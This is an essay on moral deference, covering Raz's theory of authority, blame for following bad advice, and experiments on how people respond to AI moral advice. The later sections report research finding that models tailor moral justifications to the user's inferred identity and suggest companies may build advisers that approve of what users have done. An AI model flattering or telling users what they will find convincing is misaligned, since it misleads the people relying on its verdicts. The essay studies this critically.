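A better reply is that Gillian might be able to follow an expert's verdict without believing it. If she decided in advance to do whatever the device displayed, she would wrong no more people than if she believed it, so the moral reason for believing would disappear. Pessimists who want to resist Reisner and Van Weelden therefore have good reason to give up the claim that acting without believing is irrational, though they would then lose their argument from akrasia against action deference. Whether people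 can act this way in practice depends on their circumstances. Gillian, holding a harpoon gun as a stranger comes towards her, may find it very hard to follow an instruction she doesn't believe. Ruth, who has all evening to write her report, should find it easier.

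## Does judging better give someone authority over what others do?

A driver has a duty to keep to a speed limit even if she thinks it is too low. If Nora's better judgment gave her authority over Ruth, Ruth would likewise have to do as Nora said even while unconvinced, and perhaps even when Nora was wrong.

The best-known theory of when someone has such authority is the *service conception*, which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz revisits in *The Problem of Authority*. On this theory, an authority's job is to help people do what they already have reason to do.

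### When does a directive bind?

Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains Raz's theory of authority with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. Under the *normal justification thesis*, the board has authority over a member if she would act more in line with the reasons she already has by following its rules than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The board meets this condition if she wants the club to run well and knows less than the board about how to run it.

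The ban then replaces her own reasons for and against water toys instead of adding to them. Raz calls this *preemption*. The member shouldn't count the ban as one point against bringing a slide and then bring it anyway because the day is hot and her children are bored. Ideally, the board has already considered hot days and bored children. In this respect, its decision is like a court's final judgment, which the parties can't reopen.

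Raz adds an *independence condition*, which requires that, on the matter in question, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. A member who doesn't care about water toys loses nothing by letting the board decide, but Placani says the condition might fail if making this decision were an important exercise of the member's autonomy.

The member can think the ban is silly, say so at the annual meeting, and still leave the slide at home. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, stresses that this kind of authority gives people reasons to act, not reasons to believe.

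Kirby also explains Raz's distinction between conforming to a reason and complying with it. You conform if you do what the reason favours, and you comply if you also understand the reason and act because of it. Authority helps people conform, but Hills thinks moral worth requires compliance. She could therefore accept that Nora helps Ruth conform and still say that something is missing.

### Does Nora qualify?

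If Nora is right more often than Ruth, Ruth will conform better to the reasons she has by following Nora. But Raz also says that an authority must be knowable, meaning that an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter would show that the person meets the conditions for authority. If Ruth has no way to tell whether Nora is wise or just lucky, Nora has no authority over her, even if Nora is wise.

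Kirby finds it unclear whether Raz also requires people to believe that the authority is legitimate. Hannibal could easily have noticed that his sister judged questions of fairness better than he did. But if authority required his belief, she would have no authority over him as long as he was too conceited to notice.

Even so, it sounds wrong to say that Nora has authority over Ruth. If Ruth ignores her, Ruth may wrong the trainees, but she doesn't wrong Nora, who can't complain of disobedience. Similarly, someone who ignores a smoke alarm may wrong her neighbours, even though the alarm has no right to be obeyed.

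*The Limits of Razian Authority* examines the charge that the service conception justifies too much. Scott Hershovitz, for example, objects that it doesn't rule out the legitimacy of a rational and expert dictator. Nora would be a dictator on a small scale if her good record entitled her to give Ruth orders. Raz can reply that his conditions aren't always sufficient, and Placani notes that Raz allows for other moral considerations. Enoch's argument about risk requires only that Ruth owes it to the trainees to follow the better judge, not that Nora has a right to rule.

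### Ethics committees and wise friends

Dowding, who doubts that Alon is a moral expert, distinguishes two kinds of authority. People have *content authority* if their greater knowledge is reason enough to accept what they say, as when an engineer says a bridge will hold. They have *governance authority* if we generally benefit from letting them direct us, even if we aren't sure they judge better than we do.

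Hospital ethics committees have the governance authority to stop a doctor's research, but Dowding argues that this authority comes from the law and the hospital's rules rather than from any special insight into right and wrong. Commissions that advise governments on ethics have less power. They have to give reasons for their recommendations, and governments rarely adopt every recommendation and remain responsible for the result.

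Dowding thinks that Enoch's argument is plausible only for governance authority. If governance authority requires only that following someone generally works out better, Alon can have it without holding office or coordinating anybody, and it is all that the risk argument needs. Dowding agrees that Enoch should vote as Alon says. He denies that Alon's word settles whether the war is wrong, but that is closer to an objection to believing Alon than to acting on his verdict.

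Governance authority doesn't depend on being the better judge, either. A surgeon who is wiser than everyone on the ethics committee must still wait for its approval. Nora is wise, but she has no more power to stop Ruth than any other friend has.

### Is it more important to decide for oneself?

*Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* compares an old objection to obedience with a newer one to moral testimony. Philosophical anarchists say that nobody can have a right to be obeyed, because such a right would conflict with our duty to act autonomously. Some critics of moral testimony say that nobody can have a right to be believed about morality, because we have a duty to form our own moral beliefs and so take responsibility for them and for what we do as a result.

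A pessimist could turn this into a claim about action by saying that moral questions always fail the independence condition, because deciding for oneself always matters more than getting the answer right. Even someone who judged better could then have no authority over another adult's moral decisions.

But that is hard to believe about Ruth. According to Kirby, the independence condition is mainly meant to recognise that people partly create what is valuable in their lives by choosing their own projects, commitments and relationships. This explains why Tomas should decide about chemotherapy himself. It doesn't apply to the trainees' wages, because what Ruth owes them isn't up to her.

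Some moral questions seem not to meet the condition. Suppose your father drank heavily when you were a child and now asks you to forgive him. Your sister, who is usually wiser than you about the family, says you should. If her saying so is your only reason for telling him he is forgiven, it is doubtful that you have forgiven him.

Placani also suggests that the value of acting on the right reasons and the value of deciding for oneself may be *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures both. People might then be unable to tell whether the condition is met. I can imagine this happening to someone wondering whether to tell a friend that she dislikes his fiancée. But we don't need a common scale to see that several months of other people's pay matter more than Ruth's independence on one evening.

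Besides, a pessimist who showed that the condition failed would have shown only that the adviser's word isn't binding. It could still be good evidence about what to do. Your sister has no authority over whether you forgive your father, but you would be foolish not to listen to her, and you should probably stop shouting at him in front of your children if she tells you to.

### Should Nora's verdict replace Ruth's own reasons?

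*Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley 2023) quotes Raz's argument for preemption. If you only give extra weight to an authority's view, you will still sometimes go against it, and in those cases you will make as many mistakes as before. Suppose again that Nora is right in 27 of her 34 disagreements with Ruth, and that Ruth makes 10 mistakes in a hundred if she always follows Nora. If she overrules Nora in half of their disagreements, and is no better than chance at picking which half, she makes 20.

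Quigley replies that people often know something about a particular case that makes it a good one in which to overrule the other person. Suppose that in eight of the disagreements Ruth has a specific reason to think Nora is mistaken, and that Ruth is right in six of them. If she overrules Nora only in those eight, she makes six mistakes in total, fewer than if she always obeyed.

Quigley is writing about the law, but his examples suggest what such reasons might be. In one, a government has sensibly restricted travel between districts during a pandemic. Someone you love is ill and suffering a few streets away, across a district boundary, and you could help. You aren't an expert on pandemics, but you know that the boundary had to go somewhere and that its exact position has little to do with whether you should help. In another, American health officials told the public early in the Covid pandemic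 that masks wouldn't help them, while saying that medical staff needed the masks. People with no medical training could see that this didn't make sense.

A friend's advice is less likely than a law to go wrong in the first way, because Nora is considering Ruth's own case. But Ruth may know things that Nora doesn't. For example, Ruth might have forgotten to mention that Martin has already paid half the money back. Nora could also be inconsistent. If she said last month that a manager who had done the same thing deserved a second chance, Ruth can notice the inconsistency without being the better judge.

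Raz allows people to disregard an authority's directive if it is so clearly mistaken that they don't have to think about it. For Quigley, the difficult cases are directives that merely seem suspicious, because people can't tell whether these are mistaken without weighing the considerations that, under preemption, they shouldn't act on. He suggests that people should instead have a *habit* of obeying the law, like a commuter who takes the same route every day without thinking about it but looks for another when she sees roadworks. Once something unusual has made people stop and think, they can take everything into account.

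This may be a good way to treat the law, but it is an awkward model for moral advice. Covaci worries about habits of deference, and a habit in Quigley's sense is a disposition not to deliberate. Preemption threatens deliberation less, since Raz lets people think about the excluded reasons as long as they don't act on them.

Ruth doesn't have to choose either. Quigley also discusses allowing for one's own bias by disobeying only when one is more than, say, 75% sure that the authority is wrong. Ruth could think each question through, take Nora's record into account, and overrule Nora only if she was still that sure Nora was wrong. This would keep Ruth in practice at deliberating and let her use what she knows about Martin. It wouldn't help someone like Enoch, though, if he is always more than 75% sure of his first opinion about a war.

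### Preemption of belief

Linda Zagzebski extends preemption to belief. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), she argues that another person's belief gives you a reason that replaces your own reasons if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by working it out yourself. Raz thinks experts' statements can work in a similar way, as Quigley notes, but Raz's account of the right to rule doesn't depend on this.

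Preemption seems harder to defend for belief than for action. Ruth must either report Martin or not, so there is some reason to let one person's verdict settle it. But she can be 79% sure that she must report him, and that figure can reflect both Nora's record and Ruth's own reasons. Ruth would also need her own reasons to see that Nora had gone badly wrong about something obvious. Zagzebski can reply that Ruth would then stop judging Nora trustworthy. But Ruth could do so only by relying on reasons that Nora's belief was meant to replace.

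A pessimist who values moral understanding also has more to object to in Zagzebski's view, because she asks people to base their beliefs on someone else's belief instead of on the reasons that make them true. The yacht club's board, by contrast, doesn't try to change its members' opinions about water toys.

### Who is to blame for bad advice?

If Nora had authority over Ruth, Ruth might hope that Nora would also take the blame when things went wrong. Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, gives reasons to doubt this, arguing that a false moral view doesn't excuse what a person does because of it. Anne is blameless when she puts poison in Bill's coffee, believing on good grounds that it is sugar. Dawn believes that one must always answer questions honestly, so when a man who wants to beat up her friend Ethan asks where he is, she says that he is hiding upstairs. Bill would be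 wrong to resent Anne, but Ethan may fairly resent Dawn, because she knew what she was doing. Harman thinks people are to blame when they act wrongly because they care too little about something that matters, as Dawn did about protecting her friend.

Harman also thinks that testimony can give people moral knowledge. Kevin, a teacher, can't decide whether to fail a student who has had trouble at home and hasn't handed in the main paper for the course. He asks Lois, a wise senior colleague, who emails back that it would be wrong to fail him. According to Harman, Kevin now knows that it would be wrong, even if Lois was in a hurry and gave no reasons.

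These two claims are in tension. If Lois's word can justify Kevin's belief when she is right, it can presumably also justify it when she is wrong. Suppose next year she mistakenly tells him it would be fair to fail another student, and he fails the student. It seems nobody can be to blame for acting on a justified belief he formed responsibly. So Kevin's false moral view would excuse him after all.

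Harman tentatively proposes that false moral testimony never justifies a belief, because ordinary life gives everyone enough evidence against it. If a minister Hannibal trusted had told him that daughters don't need college, Hannibal would still have had evidence from his own experience of having plans and from his daughter's disappointment. Harman admits that a bad upbringing can distort people's moral feelings. But she points out that people raised in racist or sexist communities sometimes see through what they were taught without anyone's help, though the truth can be hard to notice even when we have the evidence for it.

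This is believable about Hannibal, but much less so about Kevin. If Lois is right nine times out of ten, it would mean that every time she is wrong, Kevin has evidence strong enough to outweigh her record, even though he found the question too close to call. Harman agrees that a mathematician's word can justify a false belief about mathematics, and a close decision about a grade seems more like that case than like keeping slaves.

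Harman's account of caring offers a better defence of Kevin. He asked Lois because he cared about the student and was afraid of treating him unfairly, so if he then made a mistake, it needn't have been because he cared too little. This defence doesn't depend on what he believed, so it also works if he followed Lois's advice while doubting it. Dawn couldn't use it, even if a priest had told her never to lie, because she could see what was about to happen to Ethan.

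Lois may be to blame as well, if she answered carelessly. *Moral Responsibility for Another's Free Intentional Action* argues that a man called Stringer, who wants someone dead, can be fully to blame for a killing that another person freely carries out, just as if he had fired the gun himself. The comparison is limited because Lois meant no harm, but it suggests that blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided. The killer is no less guilty because Stringer is guilty too, and Kevin can't reduce his own blame by pointing out that Lois was careless.

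The last of the three ways of passing on responsibility that Hills considers is shared agency, but it wouldn't clear Kevin. If he and Lois failed the student together, they both bear some responsibility. Raz's theory doesn't clear him either. Kirby quotes Raz as saying that people who follow an authority remain self-reliant, because their own judgment leads them to recognise it. Kevin's own judgment led him to Lois in the same way.

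The demand for reasons may be easier to pass on to someone else. If the student asks why he failed, Kevin can send him to Lois, who at least had some reasons. But if she turns out to be wrong, Kevin is the one who should apologise and change the grade.

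## What do people do with moral advice from AI?

Kevin emailed a wise colleague about his student. A teacher in his position could now ask a chatbot instead, and psychologists have started to test what people do with the answer. Most of their experiments measure judgments, meaning what people say should be done after reading the advice. Some also measure stated intentions by asking people whether they would follow the adviser, but it is harder to find out what people then do.

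### Does it matter who gives the advice?

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in the UK on everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would fetch $300 online.

In the first experiment, 189 people read six dilemmas, each followed by four sentences of advice. For some participants the advice was always altruistic, such as keeping the promise to the uncle, and for others it was always egoistic, such as taking the $300. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but the researchers told some participants that the adviser was Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy, and told the others that it was GPT-4o. Participants then marked on a 100-point slider what they thought should be done. Those who read egoistic advice gave answers about 13 points more egoistic than those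 who read altruistic advice, and who they thought the adviser was made no significant difference. But they rated Shields as more reliable than the AI (58 against 51 out of 100), and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic.

The second experiment tested whether an AI's past performance matters. Each of 490 people answered either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, and then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI about problems of their own choosing. AdviceAI was GPT-4o, instructed either to be very useful or only to look useful. The second version suggested that one person with lazy teammates hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated the useful version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. Both groups then read the same kind of sensible-sounding advice about their original dilemma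 and answered it again.

Egoistic advice moved people about 18 points towards the egoistic option, whether they had used the useful or the useless version. Altruistic advice moved them about 6 points after the useful version and 11 after the useless one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So AdviceAI's track record had no detectable effect on people's judgments, though a track record is what should matter most to someone like Ruth, who follows Nora because Nora has usually been right. But people who had used the useless version said they were much less willing to follow AdviceAI's advice.

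Perhaps they thought AdviceAI had improved. People who had used the useless version raised their rating of it to about 1 after its last answer, which was sensible. Someone who has just seen a bad adviser say something reasonable might take that advice seriously and still not want to rely on the adviser in future.

### Do the reasons persuade anyone?

In the third experiment, 663 people used the useful version of AdviceAI and then read egoistic advice in one of three forms. Some saw the reasons from the earlier experiments. Others saw a bare recommendation, which the researchers padded to the same length by restating the dilemma. The rest saw absurd reasons, for example that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

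The bare recommendation made people's answers about 7 points more egoistic, and adding good reasons did not make it significantly more persuasive. The absurd reasons backfired, making answers about 7 points more altruistic. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this result and think it needs cautious interpretation. They conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. In Andow's survey, by contrast, people doubted that a friend's word could give them moral knowledge.

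But these people may not have been deferring. The reason to sell the laptop online is the extra $100, which anyone can see without help. A participant who reads "sell it for more money" may reconsider the $100 and decide it matters more than she had thought. She would then have supplied the reason herself, which would also explain why AdviceAI's reasons added so little. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without advice, so some of the change in answers may come from rereading the dilemma.

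Among people who saw either good reasons or no reasons, the average answer moved from 25 to 17 on a scale from −50 (fully egoistic) to 50 (fully altruistic). On average, they still thought the altruistic option was better, but less strongly. Fritz would call this a loss of confidence, which he says most plausible kinds of pessimism allow.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found much larger effects with a far more unusual dilemma. In May 2023 they asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Before answering, participants read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. The advice came with or without an argument, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT, which had written it, or to a "moral advisor".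 The table gives the percentage who then said pushing the stranger was right.

| Source of the advice | Advice in favour | Advice against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

Neither the argument nor the source made a significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that moral dilemmas are distressing, so people welcome any advice that gets them out of one and find justifications afterwards. Their data fit this explanation but don't test it directly. A simpler explanation for the size of the effect is that nobody in this experiment had committed to an answer before reading the advice, and few people have a settled opinion about pushing a stranger off a bridge, though most have one about keeping a promise to an uncle.

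### Can people distrust an adviser and still follow it?

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) studied attitudes to the advisers themselves in four experiments with 2,604 people. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK read about dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find a group of people hiding in a cellar. An AI or a human expert then gave either utilitarian advice, which favoured whatever had the best consequences overall, or advice that killing is simply wrong.

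Participants trusted the AI less than the human even when both gave the same advice. They were also less willing to trust it on other issues, and they said they would put more blame on a person who followed its advice. These differences were modest, but if Kevin wrongly failed his student on a chatbot's advice, people might judge him more harshly than if he had followed Lois's. Participants also trusted utilitarian advisers less in cases like the baby's, where killing one person is the means of saving the others. This was partly because they disagreed with the advice, but the difference remained when Myers and Everett controlled for agreement. People who agreed with an AI's recommendation expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human.

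These are ratings and stated intentions, and Myers and Everett's first experiment didn't test whether the advice changed anyone's mind. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers both trust and judgments among 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more than AI, especially when the advice was utilitarian. But their judgments tended to move towards the AI's advice, particularly when it appealed to duties and rules.

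Pearlman and Williams's bomb game showed how people can sensibly rely on teammates they don't believe. These results are odder, because people's opinions moved towards those of an adviser they said they distrusted. Either they trust AI more than they admit, or advice can change minds without much trust, perhaps by drawing attention to one of the options. In either case, someone who says in a survey that she would never take moral advice from a machine may still be influenced by it.

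### What if people know the adviser well?

In most of these experiments, participants met their adviser a few minutes before it advised them. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 American military cadets who had worked with an assistant for three months on simulated command exercises. The assistant helped them gather intelligence and check targets. It was a humanoid robot for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

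At the end, each cadet answered a question about a hypothetical war by choosing one of five options. The first would save all the civilians and sacrifice all the soldiers, with about six million deaths. The last would save all the soldiers and sacrifice all the civilians, with about four million deaths. After making a first choice, the cadets read advice from their assistant to minimise total deaths. Twenty of the cadets with a robot assistant (49%) and 10 of those with a human assistant (48%) changed their answer. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of these 30 cadets changed their answer again, 16 of them back to their first choice.

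With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between robots and humans. But it does show that the answers moved easily. About a third of all the cadets finished more protective of civilians than they had been at the start, and only one finished less so, even though each adviser recommended first one thing and then the opposite, which should more or less cancel out. The last advice seems to have had the most influence, but no group answered three times without advice, so longer reflection might have had the same effect.

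Few cadets described themselves as deferring. At most 8% of their written explanations included anything like "I was just following the assistant", and one cadet with a robot assistant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The cadets may have been right about their own reasons, but in Landes and colleagues' third experiment, AdviceAI affected participants' answers on average even though most participants said it had not.

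This experiment also measured judgments, since the cadets chose an option in a survey and did not have to give an order.

### Would people let an AI act for them?

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) let people choose their adviser. They gave 121 people in the US and the UK a questionnaire about their values and used the answers to set up three AI advisers for each person. For example, someone who cares more about her family than about success might have to choose between a promotion and time with her children. One adviser would tell her to keep the family time because being there is how she cares for her children. Another would also tell her to keep it, but because saying no now would leave her free for a bigger offer later. The third would tell her to take the promotion because the extra money would help her care for her children.

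Across eight dilemmas, participants said they would rather ask the third kind of adviser, which shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. It got 40% of the choices. The adviser that matched them on both counts got 31%, and the one that gave the right advice for the wrong reasons got 29%. ("Right" here means only that the advice fitted their answers to the questionnaire. Park and colleagues didn't check what they would have decided themselves.)

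Hills might find this encouraging. People who only wanted to be told what to do would have little reason to care about an adviser's values, and people who only wanted approval would have chosen the adviser that agreed with them completely. But people can choose an interesting adviser without thinking about what it says, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone reconsidered a decision.

Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as making an apology or screening job candidates, and could now turn down all three. They did so in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The preference for the adviser that shared only their values also disappeared. Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so the 12% and 38% figures are comparable.

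People therefore seem warier of letting an AI act for them than of hearing its opinion. But letting an AI act goes further than action deference as philosophers usually discuss it. If Ruth follows Nora's advice, she writes the report herself and can stop halfway through, whereas an AI acting for her might send it before she has second thoughts. Someone who would refuse to let an AI apologise for her might happily make the apology it recommended. All the responses were also stated intentions about imaginary tasks.

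### How does AI advice compare with an expert's?

Several experiments have asked people to rate AI's moral advice without testing whether they would take it. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. A student wrote one passage in each pair, and GPT-4 wrote the other. Before learning that a computer was involved, participants rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, and agreed with them more. Their ratings of compassion did not differ significantly.

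Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, compared GPT-4 with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. They had members of the public, business students and a panel of academics and clergy judge how useful the advice was, and found no significant difference between the two sources. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a comparison of this kind that used twenty of Appiah's columns. The researchers first gave GPT-4 one of his replies as an example, so that differences in style would not decide the result.

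*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and the ratings differed significantly on every quality except nuance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should view such tests with some skepticism because the column's questions are so difficult. Newer models might score higher.

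The ratings don't show that GPT-4o is a better moral judge than Appiah. The raters had no list of correct answers and could only compare the advice with their own moral views, so when they called it correct, they were saying that they agreed with it. If Hannibal's neighbours in the 1950s had rated advice about college savings, they might have given the highest marks to advice to save for the son and not the daughter.

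In Landes and colleagues' first experiment, participants rated the quality of altruistic advice at 79 out of 100 on average, and of egoistic advice at 39. GPT-4o had written both, so the ratings mostly reflect what it recommended and don't measure how good a moral judge it is. Krügel and colleagues' participants also rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible than identical advice from the "moral advisor".

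The choice of questions also matters. Some of Aharoni and colleagues' passages explained what is wrong with robbing a man at gunpoint. Hardly anyone needs advice about that, and a clear explanation of an obvious verdict shows that the writer explains well. Appiah's readers ask harder questions, but if he and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on a dilemma, a higher rating for GPT-4o would show only that people preferred how it expressed the point.

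If most raters can judge a question fairly well, their agreement with a verdict is some evidence for it, and a panel of academics and clergy might notice a bad argument that others miss. But Kevin needs an adviser for the cases he finds too close to call, and other people may find those cases just as hard.

### Judgments and conduct

None of these experiments observed anyone acting on an AI's moral verdict. Krügel and colleagues cite research by Margarita Leib and others on how AI-written advice affects people's honesty, which comes closer to studying conduct. But a person who cheats after reading advice to cheat may just have wanted an excuse, without thinking the adviser knew better than she did what was right.

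The slider responses in Landes and colleagues' experiments are also hard to interpret. Participants used the slider to say what they thought should be done. A participant might answer with her own view of the promise to the uncle, or with her conclusion about what to do now that an adviser has disagreed with her. Ruth's case showed that these can differ. If a participant gave her own view but decided to follow the advice, the slider would show no effect, although she was deferring in action. And a participant whose answer fell from 25 to 17 might still sell the laptop to her uncle.

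A better test would involve real money. Researchers could give each participant $10, ask how much of it she ought to share with a stranger who got nothing, and show her an AI's verdict. They would then ask for her opinion again and let her divide the money in private, so that she had no reason to show off. A comparison group would do the same without seeing a verdict. Suppose the AI's verdict is that she ought to share half. If people who still think $2 is enough give $5 more often than people in the comparison group who also think $2 is enough, some of them are probably acting on the verdict without believing it, as Tamara does when she follows her general's orders.

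## Should one act on an AI's ethical verdict?

If Google Morals, the app Howell imagined, is always right, then no one can object that it is unreliable, and any remaining objection is to deference itself.

Optimists can tell users to believe the app. Sliwa's worry about controversial questions doesn't arise, because the app is never wrong and so no equally reliable friend could disagree with it. Pessimists still object to believing it, since users would get true beliefs without the feelings or understanding that should come with them.

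It is harder to object to acting on the app's answers. If the app answers that an act is wrong, anyone who does it anyway is certain to do wrong, not just at risk of it. Hills can deny someone credit for obeying the app, and Howell can regret that she had to ask it, but neither gives her a reason to disobey. An exception might be forgiving your father, which could be hollow if you did it because an app told you to, but an app that was right about everything would tell you to work that out for yourself.

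It is also hard to act on a perfectly reliable adviser's verdict without believing it. Hana had reason to cut her shot of the crying stranger while still thinking it was probably fine, but only because Leo was sometimes wrong. If he had been infallible, his objection would have made her certain that the shot was wrong, and she could have relied on his permission as much as on his objection.

Even users of Google Morals would need some moral sense, since it answers only the questions they type. A man who doesn't notice that his jokes humiliate a colleague won't think to ask about them.

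### Does a real AI judge better?

Kevin, the teacher who couldn't decide whether to fail a student, has no such app. According to Enoch's risk argument, he should follow a chatbot only if he has good reason to think it is right more often than he is about questions like this one.

The most encouraging evidence concerns AI models' ability to notice what matters in a dilemma. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar 2026) reanalyses a benchmark for which philosophers wrote checklists of the points that a good answer to each dilemma should cover. Models' free-form answers covered only about 60% to 75% of these points. But when asked to write their own checklists for 100 dilemmas, three leading models included 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. In a larger comparison, models raised more than twice as many points that the philosophers had missed as the philosophers raised that the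 models had missed. By the benchmark's own rules, 44% of the philosophers' points were worded too narrowly, and rewording them raised the models' average score from 71% to 89%.

This is impressive, but a model with three billion parameters, tiny by current standards, included 81% of the philosophers' points, so listing considerations may be much easier than judging. Ruth already knew about both Martin's promise and the trainees' missing pay, and a list of both wouldn't have shown her which mattered more. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method can't fully test whether a model's recommendation follows from a sensible weighing of the points.

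*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested how stable AI verdicts are. Four models judged 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, along with several rewritten versions of each dispute. Changing trivial details altered the verdict in 7.5% of cases, roughly as often as it changed when a model judged the same story again. Retelling the story from a different point of view, such as the third person, altered it in 24.3%. Changing the instructions had an even larger effect. In a smaller test with three sets of instructions, the models gave the same verdict under all three only 35.7% of the time. Some of these changes were slight, since there were five possible verdicts, and all four models date from 2025 or earlier. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that verdicts on equivalent scenarios can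 also depend on the language of the question.

People are inconsistent too, and Kevin might judge his student differently after a good night's sleep. But the chatbot has only Kevin's description to go on. If he is annoyed with the student, the description will probably show it, and the verdict may reflect his annoyance instead of correcting for it. He can check this by describing the case again as the student would. If the verdict changes, he has learned very little from it.

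Training may make an AI more consistent without making it a better judge. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small Google model write rival arguments about dilemmas from classic novels, and rewarded it for the arguments it rated best. After training, it hedged far less. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But in 44% of everyday conflicts, it still sided with each party when that party told the story, almost as often as before. It also got slightly worse at picking the right moral for a fable. A larger model might have done better, but Kevin shouldn't take a firm answer as a sign of good judgment.

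Enoch trusted Alon because Enoch always ended up agreeing with him. Kevin could keep a similar record for his chatbot, but it may not show that the chatbot's verdicts are reliable. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that models adapt their moral justifications to the identity they infer for the user. A chatbot that tells Kevin what someone like him will find convincing would usually get his agreement, even when its verdicts were wrong.

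### Shared mistakes

AI models learn about morality largely from what people have written, so they are likely to pick up people's mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the criticism of Delphi, an early system that learned from a large collection of moral judgments made by a narrow section of the population. Critics objected that Delphi's makers presented it as a future source of moral judgment, not just as a summary of what those people thought. More recent models still often agree with human majorities. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports agreement of between 62% and 88%, depending on the model, on a set of 100 dilemmas. Such agreement might not have helped Hannibal's daughter, since an AI that had learned from the letters and newspapers of the 1950s might well have told her father to save for his son.

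Shared mistakes don't by themselves defeat the risk argument. Nora was a safer guide than Ruth whether or not their errors overlapped, and the same goes for an AI. If an AI makes all of Kevin's mistakes about fairness except the ones he makes when he is tired, he still does better by following the AI. But he will still make the mistakes they share, and these will be hard to find because few people will object to them.

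An AI's moral verdicts may also be consistently more lenient or more strict than people's. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models rated most topics as more morally acceptable than people did in two large international surveys. The models needn't be wrong, since the most divisive topics included homosexuality and sex before marriage, and many people would say that the survey respondents were too strict. But if an AI is lenient, its approval is weaker evidence than its objections. A user who asks whether she may publish her ex-husband's letters should take a "no" from it more seriously than a "yes".

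Asking a second AI helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice exam questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. These weren't moral questions, but models that learned from similar text may share moral errors as well.

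If Kevin is undecided and asks an AI that is right 80% of the time, he should be 80% sure of its verdict. If a second, equally reliable AI agrees and makes its mistakes independently of the first, he should be about 94% sure. But if the second AI errs in half of the cases where the first one does, he should be only about 88% sure, and he might learn more by asking Lois.

### Whose verdict is it?

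Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that the ethics of current AI systems extends the ethics of their designers and sometimes their users. An AI would have an ethics of its own only if it could derive moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. If Lu is right, Kevin is deferring to the company that designed the chatbot when he follows its ethical verdict.

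That seems to overstate the company's control. Lu accepts that designers often can't predict what their systems will do, and the systems also learn from millions of writers who don't work for the company. Besides, Nora's parents presumably shaped her moral views, and that is no reason for Ruth to ignore her. The case for acting on a verdict depends on whether the influences on it tend to make it right. Some of a company's influence may not, because a business that wants its customers to come back has a motive to build an adviser that approves of what they have done, even if its advertising promises honesty.

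A company can also replace a chatbot overnight, so the chatbot's record may belong to a version that no longer exists, whereas Nora's judgment is probably much the same as it was last year.

Lu compares an AI with its own ethics to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go with moves that professionals now study and copy. But people could tell that AlphaGo's strange moves were good because it won, and ethics has no similar result against which to check an AI's strange moral verdict.

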